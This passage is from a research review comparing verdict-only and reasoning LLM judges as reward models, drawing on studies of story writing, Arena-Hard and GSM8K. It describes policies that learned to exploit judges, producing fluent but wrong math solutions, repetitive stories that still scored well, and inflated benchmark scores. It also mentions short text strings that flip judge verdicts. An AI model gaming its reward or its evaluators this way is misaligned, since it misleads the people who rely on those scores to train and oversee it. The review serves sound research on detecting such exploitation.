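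This gold judge labelled pairs of stories to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Half of these judges learned by imitation to write only a verdict, while the other half learned to reason first, through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The team then trained policies with an online form of DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt and the judge picks the better one.

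At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test. In training, however, the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The exception was the smallest policy. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of $\Delta$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

The average lead at the peak was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight cases, the 95% interval for the lead was entirely above zero, though these intervals do not cover the variation between repeated training runs. Policies trained against reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other policies.

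Even among versions of the same judge, greater accuracy did not reliably lead to a better policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages of its training and trained a policy against each version. The judge's accuracy on the fixed test rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained against the 250-step version was better.

The gold judge that produced these ratings may have its own faults. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's best policy began with the same line. A reader might not object to one such story but would notice the repetition after reading several. The gold judge, which compared stories two at a time, still rated this policy highly.

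A second judge gave less support to the verdict-only policies. Raychev and colleagues asked a much larger Qwen3 model to compare the best policies from two of the eight settings. It preferred the verdict-only policy's story in 25 of 40 cases when the training judges had 14 billion parameters, but in only 17 of 40 when they had 4 billion, where the gold judge's ratings implied a win rate of about 69%. Some drop from the gold judge's results is normal because the team used its ratings to pick each policy's best point in training, and 40 comparisons are few. Still, the combined 42 wins in 80 are no better than chance.

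### Reconciling the two studies

The creative-writing study contradicts Liu and colleagues' main result less directly than it first appears to. Its reasoning judges learned only from whether their verdicts were correct, because the gold judge had no reasoning for them to imitate. Liu and colleagues' judges that were trained this way were also easy to exploit. Both studies suggest that outcome-only training does not produce reasoning that keeps a policy from finding exploits.

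Reasoning judges did better in the study whose gold judge reasoned, and verdict-only judges did better in the study whose gold judge gave immediate verdicts. If judges that work alike also share faults, each gold judge's scores would be biased towards policies trained by judges like itself. Raychev and colleagues suggest that their gold judge and the verdict-only judges may share preferences inherited from the original Qwen3 models, but they did not test this. Human ratings of the policies at each stage would help show how much of either result reflects better writing.

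The studies agree more clearly about the effect of judge size. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, Raychev and colleagues' best judge was the 14-billion-parameter verdict-only one. The policy trained with it peaked at 1719 Elo points, compared with 1488 for the 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge. Liu and colleagues also found that larger score-only judges were exploited later. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges stopped improving at a smaller size, with the policy peaking at 1507 for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 1451 for the 14-billion-parameter one.

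### Training the judge on human reasons

Rewarding a reasoning judge for good reasons might make it harder to exploit than training it on outcomes alone. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* tested this by training a chatbot, built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, with each of two judges developed by the Qwen team. One judge was rewarded only for correct verdicts. The other was also rewarded for giving the same reasons as human annotators, which raised its rationale consistency. The table gives the chatbot's percentage scores on the two parts of Arena-Hard-V2.

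| Chatbot | Creative writing | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.1 | 12.6 |
| Trained by the verdict-only-reward judge | 62.0 | 19.1 |
| Trained by the judge rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 69.1 | 21.2 |

The seven-point gain in creative writing is well outside the reported margins of error, which are under two points on either side, but the two-point gain on difficult prompts is not. The team suggests that creative-writing requests often contain requirements, such as a word limit or a required story element, that a judge can overlook and still reach the right verdict. A policy could then neglect those requirements without losing reward. A judge that has learned to cite specific faults should check the requirements more often.

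This explanation is plausible, but final scores on one benchmark cannot confirm it. Liu and colleagues' Llama policy scored about 90% on the same creative-writing test by exploiting the judge's flaws. A higher score there could mean that a chatbot writes better or that it has become better at getting high scores from language models. Because the Qwen team's method uses reasons that came from people, its trained judge is less likely than one that imitates a gold judge to have picked up the faults of the model that scores the benchmark. To show that the trained judge was harder to exploit, the team would need to compare its rewards with independent ratings throughout training.

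### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

In mathematics, researchers can count a judge's mistakes without relying on another model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on GSM8K problems against judges that read a solution and answered yes or no without giving reasons. The policies learned to write fluent but wrong solutions that the judges accepted.

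Judges that were more accurate at the start of training tended to be fooled less. A Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 45% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 99% later, while the 7-billion-parameter version went from 16% to 47%. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the rank correlation between a judge's initial accuracy and how badly it was eventually fooled was -0.69, with a wide 95% interval from -0.94 to -0.14.

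Initial accuracy may have been more informative here than in the other two studies because Wang measured it on the starting policies' own solutions, while the other studies used responses collected elsewhere. The result suggests that rationales could help if reasoning makes a judge better at spotting wrong answers from the policy it will train, since the policy may then exploit it less. Wang's judges wrote no reasons, so the study does not test this. They also had no special training as judges, and Wang cites other work in which more accurate mathematical verifiers were still exploited, particularly after fine-tuning.

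Generative reward models can fail completely even in mathematics. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a policy that earned the maximum reward from one while its accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. Wang notes that researchers have also found short pieces of text that can reverse the verdicts of language-model judges.

### Comparisons with scalar reward models

Existing comparisons between generative and scalar reward models used much milder optimisation. Critique-out-Loud models did slightly better than scalar ones in best-of-16 selection, and RIGHTDIFF did slightly better than a scalar Skywork model at choosing pairs for a single round of DPO. These results favour the models that write rationales, but they measure performance before a policy has been optimised enough to be likely to exploit the reward model's faults.

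The divergence between a policy and its starting model gives a rough idea of how mild best-of-16 is. For best-of-N, this divergence is at most

$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is about 1.8 for $N = 16$. In Wang's experiments, the smaller policy had reached a divergence of 5.0 to 7.3 by the time it had clearly begun to fool a 3-billion-parameter judge. For the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge, the figure was 13.5 to 15.8 in the two runs that recorded it. Even the lowest of these values would require best-of-N with about 400 responses per prompt. Different tasks and judges will have different thresholds, but a comparison at $N = 16$ could easily miss a fault that reinforcement learning would find.

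Short training runs have the same limitation. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy against a scalar Skywork model for 600 steps, and it did not lose factual accuracy, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments the sharp rise in gold scores began only after 700 to 1,000 steps. A fair test would train a scalar model, a score-only judge and a reasoning judge from the same base model and the same human preferences. It would then train the same policies against each of the three for long enough to exploit them, while people rated the responses throughout.
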